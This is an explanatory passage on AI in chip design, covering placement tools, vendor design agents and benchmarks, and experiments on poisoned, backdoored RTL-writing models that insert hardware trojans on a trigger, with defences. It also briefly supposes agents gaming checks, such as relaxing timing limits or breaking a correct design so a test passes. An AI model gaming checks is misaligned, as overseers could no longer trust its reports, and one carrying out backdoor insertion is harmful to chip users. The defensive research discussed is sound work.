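AlphaChip also does only part of the layout work. For the TPU in the Nature paper, Google used annealing to improve AlphaChip's layouts slightly and commercial software to place the standard cells. An outside company did the detailed wiring and distributed the clock signal.

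Researchers are still trying to make the early estimates match the finished chip more closely. *PPAPlace* (2026), for example, proposes placement objectives that span several design stages.

### Tuning the design tools

Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus are commercial optimisers that avoid part of this problem. They adjust the settings of ordinary design software, such as the relative priority of timing and power. Twenty settings with three options each give about 3.5 billion combinations, so the optimiser runs the design software with only some of them, scores the resulting layouts and uses the scores to choose what to try next. The scores can come from the design software's own timing and power analysis, which reflects the finished chip much more closely than AlphaChip's estimates do. However, each trial can take hours or days.

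The public performance figures come from the vendors. Cadence advertised up to ten times the productivity and up to 20% better power, performance and area when it launched Cerebrus in 2021. Synopsys announced in 2023 that customers had used DSO.ai for 100 commercial tape-outs, with power savings of up to 25%. The "up to" figures are best cases, and neither company published, alongside its figures, the designs and settings an outsider would need to check them.

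Some of the gain in such figures can also come from trying many times rather than from learning. Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip nine times on the same circuit, changing at most the random starting point. The total of all timing misses averaged 160 nanoseconds, but the best run had only 60. Anyone who compared that run with a single typical one would report a 63% improvement that came only from repeated runs. A customer might not mind, because the layout would still be better. To show that the learning helps, though, a vendor should compare its optimiser with the same number of runs on randomly chosen settings.

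### AlphaEvolve's circuit change

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, changed a circuit's logic, which AlphaChip and the tuning tools leave to other people and software. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its general method. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models then propose changes, and the system keeps the highest-scoring programs that are still correct and builds on them.

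Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve reports that the system found a simple code change that removed unnecessary bits from an already highly optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit remained correct, and Google planned to include the change in a future TPU. The paper also reports that the software that turns code into gates had found the same saving independently. The change therefore probably made little or no difference to the finished chip. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, so this kind of work has spread beyond Google.

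Testing alone can't show that such a change is safe. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking a billion per second would take 585 years. Engineers can instead use formal equivalence checking, which proves that the old and new circuits give the same outputs. If a bit is unnecessary only because the rest of the chip never sends certain values, engineers have to include that assumption in the proof and check that it is true. Google has not described its verification in enough detail to show whether it needed such an assumption.

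### What sign-off can and cannot catch

All these systems can search freely because other software and people decide what Google or a vendor's customer actually manufactures.

| Question | AlphaChip | DSO.ai and Cerebrus | AlphaEvolve on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it set? | Positions of macros | Settings of design tools | Circuit code |
| Who approves? | Chip designers decide whether to use a layout | Engineers choose among finished runs | TPU designers |
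| What limits bind it? | A filter on overlap and density, then sign-off | The settings and ranges that engineers allow, then sign-off | The evaluator, verification of the circuit, then sign-off |
| What happens when it fails? | Engineers use another layout | The company loses computing time and keeps its old settings | Designers reject the change; an error they miss goes into every chip |

Sign-off is a strong check on a placement tool. It tests whether the layout's shapes and connections are correct, whether signals arrive on time at various temperatures and voltages, and whether enough power reaches every part of the chip. AlphaChip only moves components, so if a fault in it altered a connection, comparing the layout with the netlist should reveal the change.

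A mistake in the circuit code would pass that comparison, so AlphaEvolve's changes need checking much earlier than AlphaChip's. Sign-off also relies on models of the manufacturing process and on the operating conditions that engineers chose to test. It normally doesn't measure the empty space in a layout where an attacker could later add gates.

Sign-off checks only that a layout meets minimum requirements. A layout that uses 5% more power than necessary passes if it stays within the power budget. A faulty or corrupted placement tool could therefore make every chip slightly worse without causing any of them to fail a check. Investigators might also struggle to find out how a tool produced a particular layout, because AlphaChip does not reliably reproduce its results. Cheng and colleagues ran it twice on the same machine with the same settings and random seed, and training succeeded once and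 failed once. Their annealing program produces exactly the same layout every time.

A company that uses a learned placer could also run annealing on the same blocks, finish both layouts and have engineers compare them without knowing which is which, as Google did in 2020. The extra placement run would add little cost. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the BlackParrot layout cost about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with annealing. Finishing a second layout would take more time, but the company could do that for a random sample of blocks. If the learned placer began to lose these comparisons, engineers would know to investigate it even though its layouts still passed sign-off.

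## Announcements and tests of language-model agents in chip design

A language-model agent writes the circuit itself, whereas a placement tool only moves components. The agent often writes the circuit's tests too, so the same misunderstanding can get into both. In 2026 the three large suppliers of design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all announced agents that they call autonomous. Most of these products were in evaluation or early access at the time, and the speed figures come from the suppliers. Outside tests show that current models write small blocks of RTL well, but the best agent completed only about a fifth of the tasks in a demanding new test of verification.

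### From specification to finished block

Suppose a chip needs a buffer between two circuits that work at different speeds. The specification asks for a first-in-first-out buffer with 16 entries and a "full" signal that tells the sender to wait. An agent would typically go through these steps:

1. It reads the specification and lists the behaviours the buffer must have.
2. It writes the RTL for the storage, the full signal and the pointers that track where to write and read next.
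3. It writes a testbench, which feeds inputs to the design, and a reference model, a simpler program that predicts the right outputs.
4. It runs both in a simulator.
5. It reads the errors, for example that a value came out one clock tick late.
6. It revises the code and runs the tests again, perhaps dozens of times.
7. It hands over the RTL, the tests and a report.

The sixth step requires some judgement, because a mismatch between the design and the test may come from an error in the test. *VHDLSuite* (2026), a study of models writing circuits in the hardware language VHDL, describes a test for which the model derived the wrong expected value. The value should have had its top 20 bits set, and somebody had to correct it. An agent that trusts such a test may break a correct design to make the test pass.

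Commercial systems often divide the steps among several agents. In the version Synopsys presented in March 2026, separate agents write the RTL, plan the tests, run formal proofs, measure coverage (how much of the design the tests exercise) and debug. Another agent coordinates them.

### What a person does at each level

Synopsys sorts these systems into five levels of autonomy. The table combines *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows* (Krishnamoorthy, 2025), an article by a Synopsys executive, with *Agentic AI and the Future of Engineering* (Nenni, 2026), a report of a speech by the company's chief executive. Synopsys describes the person's job most clearly at levels 2 and 5. The descriptions of that job at the other levels are partly inferred from what the software does.

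| Level | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | An assistant answers questions and writes scripts and design files | Gives each instruction, then checks and uses the output |
| L2 | Specialised agents each do one kind of task | Assigns the tasks and puts the results together |
| L3 | Several agents coordinate to complete a longer piece of work | Sets the goal and reviews the result |
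| L4 | The system judges its own results and changes the steps, settings and even input files to improve them | Decides what counts as a good result and supervises |
| L5 | The system plans and creates an entire subsystem | Enters the product specification |

Level 4 deserves more attention than it gets, because a design tool's input files can include the timing limits the circuit must meet. An agent that may edit those files could get a circuit that is too slow to pass the timing check by relaxing the limit. A company should therefore decide file by file what the agent may change.

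In October 2025, Krishnamoorthy placed the field at level 1. In March 2026, Synopsys still described level 5 as early and exploratory. Three months later, Cadence (2026) announced that its agent had reached "Level-5 autonomy". Cadence may mean something different by the term, since its announcement contains no definition that an outsider could test. The levels also don't specify who approves the result. A level 5 system might hand its subsystem to engineers who spend a month checking it, or send it straight to layout.

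### The announcements of 2026

Cadence moved first, launching ChipStack, an agent for writing and verifying RTL, in early access in February. It advertised productivity gains of up to ten times. Among the customers quoted in the announcement, Altera said its verification effort had fallen about tenfold "in some areas", while Qualcomm was evaluating the product. Tenstorrent, which designs AI processors, reported that formal verification of three important blocks took up to four times less time in a three-month evaluation. Tenstorrent's result is the most informative because the company specified the task, the number of blocks and the period. Cadence also cited over 1,000 tape-outs in the announcement, but these involved its older assistants and design-setting optimisers.

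The "Level-5" version followed in June. According to the full announcement in I-Connect007 (2026), Nvidia's engineers will each use it to run hundreds of simulations. Cadence claims that it makes validation over 40 times faster, cutting a typical five-week loop to less than a day. The announcement describes Nvidia's use as still to come, and Cadence expected to offer the version to early-access customers in the second half of the year.

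At the Design Automation Conference in July, Synopsys announced an agent that runs the whole verification cycle, from test plan to debugging. Synopsys (2026) claims "up to 50X faster time-to-validated RTL" and 20% more coverage. A footnote gives the baseline as traditional workflows without the company's agent technology, which could cover many different workflows. The coverage figure is also ambiguous, since a 20% increase from 80% could mean 96% if it is relative or 100% if it is in percentage points. Customers were evaluating the system, and Synopsys planned to release it in the second half of 2026.

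A day later, Synopsys (2026) announced a debugging workflow on Microsoft's Discovery research platform. The gain was much smaller, with the workflow cutting the debugging cycle by 25% to 40% in early evaluations, making debugging about 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. The announcement's summary describes the workflow as "used by AMD", but the body describes AMD as "actively evaluating" such workflows for its next products.

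Verification takes roughly half of project time in Siemens' survey. Even if an agent really made all of that work 50 times faster, a project would still take about 51% as long as before if nothing else changed. Engineers would also need time to check the agent's work.

Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) presents the company's agents as able to check their own work. Its main example is library characterisation, which means calculating each standard cell's speed and power use at different temperatures and voltages. In the example, an engineer tells the agent to characterise the libraries and fix any problems, then goes to bed. Siemens claims that the agent makes the work more than ten times faster, reducing weeks to days.

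This task suits an agent because Siemens' simulation software can check each answer against the physics of the cell. The software could not check a buffer's size this way, because buffers with 15 and 16 entries are both physically possible. Siemens says its agents are running in production but names no customer for this workflow.

| Product | Supplier's speed claim | Status when announced | Named users |
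|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence ChipStack, February | Up to 10 times the productivity | Early access | Altera, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent, in early deployment or evaluation |
| ChipStack "Level-5", June | Over 40 times faster validation | Early access expected in the second half of 2026 | Nvidia, in the future |
| Synopsys verification agent, July | Up to 50 times faster | Demonstrated; release planned for the second half of 2026 | None |
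| Synopsys debugging workflow, July | 25% to 40% shorter cycle | Available for evaluation | AMD, evaluating |
| Siemens characterisation agent, July | Over 10 times faster | In production, according to Siemens | None |

*Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026), an industry analysis, lists named customers and audited baselines among the things still to watch for at Synopsys. Burke's firm works for many technology companies, but the analysis still warns that hardware engineers treat autonomy levels as marketing until somebody proves them. Burke also notes that all three suppliers use Nvidia's technology, and Nvidia uses their agents to design its next chips. The shared technology includes OpenShell, software that restricts which tools and data an agent can reach. OpenShell can keep an agent away from secret files, but it doesn't check whether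 the agent has understood the specification.

### Agents for TSMC's layouts

Siemens and TSMC announced an agent in September that fixes violations of layout rules, such as two wires lying too close together. The agent works with Calibre, Siemens' software for checking layouts. It might move one of the wires, and Calibre can then check the new layout against TSMC's rules, so the check does not depend on the agent. A moved wire can still delay a signal, so the design team has to repeat its timing checks as well. Engineers sometimes waive a violation instead of fixing it, and a waiver would need a person's approval much more than a moved wire would. Evertiq's *Siemens, TSMC advance AI-powered chip design automation* (2026) does not mention whether the agent may waive violations, and it gives no performance figures.

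TSMC's AI Design Kit supplements the company's ordinary design kits with technical information and guidelines in a form that an agent can use. It begins with A14, an upcoming process with 3.6 times as many design rules as TSMC's N5 family. Design & Reuse's *Inside TSMC’s Evolving Design Ecosystem*, an interview with TSMC director Aveek Sarkar, introduced the kit in September, and TSMC showed it at a workshop in Munich in late November.

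*TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips* (Faisal, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent from Cadence or Synopsys received a request in ordinary language and used the kit to prepare a procedure for placing and wiring an A14 design. For larger projects, TSMC proposes a coordinating agent at the customer's site, with specialised agents for timing, power and rule violations. The kit covers only the physical layout. TSMC has not shown agents taking a chip from specification to tape-out without people, and it gave no date for commercial release.

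TSMC projects that digital design will become three to five times as productive and that a typical development cycle will fall from about 18 months to 12 or less. These projections are hard to reconcile if the kit speeds up only layout. To save six months, layout would have to take up nine of the original 18 months if it became three times as fast, or seven and a half if it became five times as fast. Layout also overlaps with verification, so finishing it early may bring the tape-out forward by less than the time saved on layout. TSMC may be counting savings from other tools, or from fewer repeated attempts.

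### Tests of RTL writing and verification

Current models score close to the maximum on older tests of RTL writing. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly at Stanford University, gave each model a specification, design tools and up to 60 turns to write both the RTL and a reference model. The researchers checked each against a hidden, human-reviewed reference, so a model gained nothing if its RTL and reference model merely agreed with each other.

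| Model | Range on three older tests | New test, RTL correct | New test, reference model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.7% to 99.4% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.0% to 98.0% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% to 98.0% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.3% to 92.3% | 68.3% | 65.0% |

The scores on the older tests are also for RTL. The new test covers areas such as AI, cryptography and signal processing. It has 60 tasks, so DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra is only two tasks. Small differences near 100% on the older tests also mean little, because some of their questions are faulty. For example, *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) found that a test could require the design's top module to have a name that the task description did not give.

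Verification is much harder. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 95 verification tasks, which 19 experts spent three months preparing. The designs range from 142 to 22,722 lines of code. An agent receives the specification and can run simulations, but never sees the RTL. It must write a list of features, a test plan and a complete testbench with a reference model. The researchers then run the testbench on the correct design and on ten altered versions, each with a plausible bug. For instance, one altered buffer drops an item if it is identical to the one before, so only a test that sends the same value twice in a row will catch the bug.

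The best combination of agent and model, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks, or 21%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16. To succeed, a testbench has to accept the correct design, catch the bugs, cover enough of the design and contain an exactly correct reference model. This standard is strict, and a testbench that narrowly fails it might still be useful to an engineer.

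The reasons for failure are more worrying than the headline score. Qian and colleagues found that high coverage did not reliably mean that a testbench caught bugs. They also found that failures often began with an incomplete feature list or test plan, and an agent will probably never test a behaviour it has left off its list.

The suppliers' claims could still be true despite these results, because Qian and colleagues tested general-purpose agents, and a product with specialised tools and an engineer on hand may do much better. The results do show that a high score for writing RTL is weak evidence of skill at verification, and that coverage, one of the two measures Synopsys advertises, is a poor substitute for counting the bugs an agent finds.

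Tests written by people can also be poor. *NotSoTiny* (2025), another benchmark, examined the tests that came with its collection of hardware projects. The median project's tests covered about 67% of the design and contained one assertion, a statement of something that must be true. An agent's code could pass such tests and still contain many bugs.

### Complete processors

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an agent took 12 hours, without human help, to turn a 219-word list of requirements into several versions of a processor that can run Linux. The result was a layout ready for tape-out, with a clock speed of 1.48 GHz and roughly the performance of a low-power Intel laptop chip from 2011. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on research tools for hardware design, cites a follow-up in which an agent from the same team built an AI inference accelerator in 80 hours.

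The layout was ready for tape-out, but Krishna and colleagues report no results from a manufactured chip in their summary of the work, so the performance figure presumably comes from simulation. The processor measures only 70 by 70 micrometres, and about 20,000 copies would fit on one square centimetre. Processors of this type are among the best-documented designs in the field, and a model's training data probably includes many examples. A new accelerator has far more parts, and there are fewer earlier designs like it.

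Other teams keep an engineer involved. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes agents that designed two simple processors with an engineer's guidance, especially in debugging and in turning the code into logic gates. Mohammed prepared one of the processors for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can reconfigure. Using an FPGA is a cheap way to try a design on real hardware before paying for masks. OpenAI's Jalapeño did reach custom silicon, but with models assisting a team of engineers.

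### A buffer with 15 entries

The buffer from the beginning of this section shows how an agent's test can pass for the wrong reason. A buffer with 16 slots needs one pointer to the next slot to write and another to the next slot to read. With four-bit pointers, the two are equal both when the buffer is empty and when it is full, so the circuit cannot distinguish these states by comparing the pointers. A common solution is to leave one slot unused and raise the full signal at 15 items. Another is to give each pointer an extra bit, which makes all 16 slots usable.

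Suppose the agent takes "16 entries" to mean 16 slots, one of which stays empty, and writes the RTL that way. Its test writes 15 items and checks for the full signal, which appears. The items come out in the right order. Every line of code has run, so coverage is 100%, and the report to the engineer lists no errors.

The designer of the sending circuit read the same specification and assumed that an empty buffer had room for 16 items, so the circuit sends bursts of 16 without checking the full signal partway through. The last item is lost whenever the receiver stalls for an entire burst. That may happen so rarely that simulations of the whole chip miss it, and sign-off would not catch it either.

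One remedy is to have somebody else write the tests. In *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026), the part of the system that generates tests sees only the specification, never the RTL. It can't copy a misreading from the code, though it may make the same one by itself. Let p be the chance that the designer misreads a requirement, and c the chance that the test writer then misreads it in the same way. If the tests are otherwise thorough, the chance of an undetected misreading is

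p × c

For a specification with 500 requirements and p at 2%, the designer misreads about ten. If one agent uses the same reading for both design and test, c is 1 and all ten stay hidden. If c is 0.4, about four stay hidden. c falls to 2% only if the two readers err independently, which leaves about one hidden misreading in every five such projects. An ambiguous phrase raises c because it tends to mislead readers in the same way. A separate test writer who reads the number correctly can also fail to test it, for example by never writing a sixteenth item before reading one out.

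Formal proof deals with that last problem. An engineer can approve the precise property that the full signal is on when the buffer holds 16 unread items and off when it holds fewer. The proof software checks every possible sequence of inputs and would quickly find that the faulty buffer turns the signal on at 15 items.

However, a proof shows only that the design satisfies the stated property. "The buffer never accepts an item while the full signal is on" is a sensible property, but the faulty buffer satisfies it too. If a model translates the English specification into properties, it can also write 15 instead of 16. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) describes a system that uses models in this way and includes a step to repair properties that contradict the specification, omit a condition or forbid legal behaviour. The person therefore has to approve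 the property itself, because approving only the English sentence would not catch a misreading.

Having a different model review the design would offer some protection if someone had deliberately corrupted the first model. But models from different makers can miss the same thing. In one case from *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models as reviewers, two OpenAI models and one Google model all overlooked a faulty reset. The OpenAI models still got credit for rejecting the design, although they had objected to a valid line of code. *RTLReviewBench* also found that model reviewers often reject correct RTL. An engineer who receives many false alarms will start to skim them and may miss the real warning about the buffer.

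Disagreement between models is still a useful sign that a requirement is unclear. *SpecLoop* (2026) has one model write a specification from existing RTL and another rebuild the RTL from that specification, then formally checks whether the two circuits match. If they do not, the specification may be ambiguous or the second model may have misread it. A person who knows what the chip is for has to decide between 15 and 16.

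The easiest protection against this mistake is probably for the engineer to write the boundary case by hand, specifying that the sixteenth item must go in and the seventeenth must wait. A chip has thousands of such numbers, so nobody could do this for all of them. The agent could list every number in the specification and how it interpreted each one, and engineers could check the ones that two blocks depend on.

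### Where engineers keep approval

Engineers' accounts suggest that companies have so far given agents mostly repetitive work whose results they can check. In Siemens' *Is Agentic IC Design the Next Big Thing?*, an account of a panel in autumn 2025, engineers from Google, Nvidia, NXP and two other companies said they used agents, though still at an early stage. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026), by the engineer Alex Starr, describes a round of tests that can involve millions of simulations and produce thousands of problems, which agents help group and prioritise. Grouping a problem wrongly may waste time or delay attention to it, but does not change the chip. Starr adds that AI workflows at AMD must still pass the established validation, and that teams have to choose where to apply human oversight.

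Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI* describes verification as a safer place to use AI than design, because more levels of testing follow. This is true when an agent adds to the tests people have written, but much less so when it replaces those tests, because nothing in the results shows that a test is missing, and the later levels may rely on the same interpretation of the specification.

The same article quotes William Wang, chief executive of the design-agent company ChipAgents, who argues that an agent should have exactly the access rights of the person using it. That rule is sensible for keeping secrets but too permissive to keep the tests independent of the design, because if an engineer can edit both the RTL and the tests, the agent can too. A company could instead let the design agent run the tests but not change them or the approved properties. If the agent flags a test as wrong,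 it would have to ask the engineer responsible for that test, who would then see the question about 15 and 16 before the design goes to the factory.

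## Experiments with corrupted models and training data

The missing buffer slot was an accident, but an attacker could deliberately cause something worse by corrupting the model that writes the circuit or the examples it learns from. Researchers have repeatedly done this in the laboratory. Three defences published in 2026 cut the success rate of such attacks, which was around 90% in most cases, to between 2% and 37%. However, the tests used small open models, mostly simple circuits, and attacks that were not designed to beat the defences.

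### Poisoning, backdoors and misleading inputs

Data poisoning means slipping bad examples into a model's training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input. An RTL-writing model with a backdoor would produce ordinary code for most requests but insert a hardware trojan when a request contains the trigger. An attacker without access to the training data can instead alter an input just enough to make an uncorrupted model give a wrong answer. Researchers measure all these attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants.

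Chip design is vulnerable to corrupted training data partly because good data is scarce. Companies keep their RTL secret, and old designs are a poor substitute for new ones. *The Dark Side* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on a small 40-nanometre Arm processor, which should not be expected to do well on a 5-nanometre server processor. Model builders therefore want the recent designs that companies guard most closely, but often have to use public code instead.

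Public code is of mixed quality. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) began with a public collection of 27,000 specifications paired with RTL, of which only 12,000 pairs passed simulation. A language model wrote the tests, so some of the rejected code may have been correct. More importantly, a trojan that doesn't change the circuit's ordinary behaviour can pass such tests. In *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026) warn that this makes it risky to fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised examples) with code from public repositories.

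Outsourcing adds to the problem. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) describes a design company that cannot send its secret designs to a cloud service, so it downloads a small model that somebody else has fine-tuned. The company can test the model but cannot find out everything that went into it.

People have also used language models to add hardware trojans to designs, according to NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws*.

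### Early work on printing defects

The first experiments of this kind in chip design concerned hotspots, places in a layout that are likely to print badly even though they satisfy the design rules. Physics simulation finds hotspots accurately but slowly, so researchers trained neural networks to detect them in images of the layout.

In *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019) imagined a supplier trying to sell a poor circuit block to a customer who checks it with a neural network that detects hotspots, the parts of a layout likely to print badly. Small changes to the layout, covering 0.5% of its area on average, made the network miss hotspots in up to 99.7% of attempts. The changes obeyed the design rules, and most of the altered layouts still printed badly in simulation. Retraining the network on altered layouts made it about three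 times as robust.

In *Bias Busters*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a dishonest employee adds poisoned layouts to the training data. Two networks trained on this data missed 81% and 84% of the hotspots that carried the attacker's mark. On ordinary layouts, their accuracy changed by only about one percentage point, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

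The defenders generated up to 500 slightly altered versions of every training layout and used simulation to find which would print badly. Some altered versions of good layouts turned out to be bad, so the mark now appeared on both good and bad layouts, and the networks stopped associating it with good ones. The defenders did not need to know what the mark looked like.

With 500 versions per layout, the attack succeeded in only 3% of cases on one network and 1% on the other, which is about three misses and one miss because the test had just 106 marked hotspots. Accuracy on ordinary layouts stayed the same or improved. The main drawback was computing time. At 0.9 seconds per version, 500 versions of each of about 22,000 layouts would take one processor thread roughly 115 days, although a company could split the work among many machines. Fifty versions per layout were enough to cut the attack's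 success to 8% on the simpler network.

This defence works because simulation can provide the correct answer for any altered layout. RTL has no equally convenient check, because whether a circuit is correct depends on what its designers intended.

### The gap in fab research

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on virtual metrology or fab scheduling. The closest is a short study by researchers at Arizona State University and Intel. *Digital Twin Based Cyber-Attack Detection for Manufacturing Systems* (Sivasubramanian, Pedrielli and colleagues, 2021) simulated a machine that spins a wafer to coat it evenly, and falsified the thickness reading that the machine uses to choose its speed. The final thickness changed by less than 10% and was hard to tell from normal variation, but the spin speed gave a clearer sign that something was wrong. Although the study involved no learned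 model, the result suggests that a fab should monitor the settings its controllers choose as well as the wafers. This would also help against biased predictions that can go unnoticed in process control.

Research outside chipmaking offers some parallels. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) examines poisoned inspection models, and a general survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes how altered observations can cause reinforcement-learning agents to make very bad decisions. A scheduling agent reads the number of lots waiting at each machine, so false counts might mislead it too. A hard filter on the agent's choices would help only if the filter used data that the attacker had not changed. These are reasons to run the experiment in a simulated fab, but they don't show how a real scheduler would respond.

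### Filtering the training data

*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) is meant to remove poisoned examples before a model is trained on them. It turns each circuit in the training data into a graph of how data flows through it. A neural network estimates from the graph how likely the circuit is to contain a trojan, and SafeTune drops the example if the estimate is too high. A second model scores the wording of the accompanying request for risk, and SafeTune keeps the safest of several rewordings. After training, a separate layer can reword each user's request before it reaches the RTL-writing model.

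The researchers fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 examples and tried 125 requests designed to produce trojans. The requests covered two types of encryption circuit, a microcontroller, a serial port and a memory.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Attack success, CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtering the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewording requests | 37% | 40% |
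| Both | 33% | 37% |

Filtering alone barely helped. Rezakhani and colleagues do not report how many poisoned examples the filter missed, but even a fairly good filter may not be enough. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter catches 80% of them without removing any good ones. The remaining 100 make up about 1% of the data. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in one model's training data, attacks succeeded 92% of the time at 5% and 46% at 1%, so this filter would only halve the attack's success rate.

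The filter may have contributed slightly more than the table suggests. Based on the results for the five circuit types, attacks still succeeded about 41% and 42% of the time with rewording alone, not 37% and 40% as in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference. Either way, rewording accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. It helped least with the microcontroller, where attacks still succeeded 72% and 64% of the time with both defences.

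Filtering barely reduced the models' ability to write correct code. On VerilogEval, a standard test of small RTL tasks, Qwen's score stayed at 37.1% and CodeLlama's fell from 32.6% to 32.0%. The paper does not specify whether these scores include the rewording of requests, which seems more likely to cause errors, since a careless rewording could turn a buffer of 16 entries into one of 15. Yang and colleagues tested rewording by a different model, GPT-5. With reworded requests, CodeLlama scored 43% on one set of tasks, compared with 48% for a clean version given the original requests.

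SafeTune's filter was also tested under easier conditions than it would face in practice. The researchers used ChatGPT to expand 70 known trojans into 2,500 examples, and drew on these both to train the filter and to test the defence. The filter has not been tested against unfamiliar kinds of trojan or an attacker who knows how it works.

### Protection while the model writes

A company that uses somebody else's model usually can't filter the model's training data. Semantic Consensus Decoding instead acts while the model is generating text. It assumes that attackers prefer to hide triggers in wording that does not affect what the circuit does, such as remarks about style or quality, because a trigger that changed the circuit's function would be rarer in normal use and easier to find by testing.

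A small extra model first strips the request down to its functional requirements. For each piece of code it is about to write, the RTL-writing model then scores the possible continuations twice, once from the full request and once from the stripped one. The method combines the two sets of scores:

combined score = s + w × (f − s), where w = e^(−βD)

Here f is a continuation's score from the full request, s is its score from the stripped request, and D measures how much the two sets of scores differ overall. The constant β, normally 1.5, controls how quickly the full request loses influence as D grows. If D is 0.1, w is about 0.86, and the full request has most of the influence. If D is 2, w is only about 0.05, and the text that the small model removed has almost no effect.

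Yang and colleagues tested a defense against three known attacks on three open models of about 7 billion parameters, using the 156 tasks of VerilogEval and the 56 of ResBench. The defense cut average attack success on VerilogEval from about 89% to 2.2%. For ResBench, two tables covering the same setting imply different rates, 1.4% and about 2.6%. Rewording requests with GPT-5 was a much weaker defense, leaving attack success at 24% on VerilogEval.

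Protection depends heavily on β. At 0.5, one model was already fully protected, but attacks on CodeLlama still succeeded 88% of the time on VerilogEval. Yang and colleagues chose 1.5 after seeing the results on these same tests. A company with a different model could not tune β this way because it would not have the attacker's trigger, so it should probably choose a higher value and accept a small loss of quality.

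The defence did not seem to reduce how often the models wrote correct code, and the paper reports that it raised CodeLlama's VerilogEval score by almost nine percentage points. That gain is doubtful because the published scores for CodeLlama with the defence, such as 43.18% and 47.62%, are impossible with 156 tasks. They fit totals of 132 and 84, so the researchers may have compared different sets of tasks. The other two models gained 0.2 and 3.0 points, and their scores fit 156 tasks.

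The stripping step can also go wrong. Two engineers checked 100 stripped requests and found 80 complete, 17 partly wrong and 3 seriously wrong. The small model may remove a word that expresses a real requirement, such as "efficient" in a request for an efficient circuit. The two sets of scores are then likely to disagree, and when they do, the method favours the request that lacks the requirement. Engineers could reduce this risk by reading the short stripped request before the model writes anything.

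The researchers measured attack success only for the kind of trojan they planted and searched for. They discuss triggers hidden in functional requirements but did not test any. Their proof that an attacker's influence has an upper limit assumes that no such triggers exist and simplifies how a trigger changes the scores. They sensibly call the method a first line of defence and recommend following it with formal verification and trojan detection.

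The method also needs the model's scores for every possible continuation. A company can get these from a model on its own computers, but cloud services usually do not provide them, so the supplier of a cloud model would have to run the defence.

### Repairing a compromised model

RTLGuard tries to remove the backdoor itself. The company first trains a small "teacher" model on RTL that it trusts. It then trains the suspect model, the "student", on the same kind of trusted examples while pulling it towards the teacher. The training minimises

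loss = code error + 0.9 × output difference + 0.03 × internal difference

The code error is low when the student predicts the trusted code well. The output difference measures the gap between the two models' probabilities for each next piece of code, and the internal difference measures the gap between their internal representations. Training changes only a small set of added parameters, which keeps the cost down. The company doesn't need to know the trigger, and it discards the teacher afterwards.

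Rezakhani and colleagues poisoned four open models and repaired each with teacher models of different sizes. They measured how often the attack succeeded on 100 requests and how often the models wrote correct code on VerilogEval. The table gives the results for each model's best teacher.

| Student | Attack success, before and after repair | Correct code before poisoning | Poisoned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
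| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91%, 16% | 32.1% | 19.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 94%, 18% | 41.7% | 17.9% | 43.6% |
| CodeV-R1 | 68%, 16% | 57.1% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 93%, 18% | 35.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% |

The smallest teachers left attack success at 20% to 32%. On 100 requests from another source, the best results were slightly better, at 12% to 16%.

Three of the repaired models wrote more correct code than before the poisoning, probably because the repair also trained them further on good RTL. CodeV-R1, the strongest model, regained very little of what it had lost. Its best teacher was a general coding model with 3 billion parameters, and training it to match a weaker model may have limited its recovery. With an even smaller teacher, its score fell to 20.5%.

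This limits the method's usefulness, because a company that wants to repair a strong model may need a trusted teacher that is nearly as good, and could then use the teacher instead. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the best repair of all with a teacher of its own size. The paper doesn't give the teachers' own scores, so it is unclear whether the repaired students were worth using.

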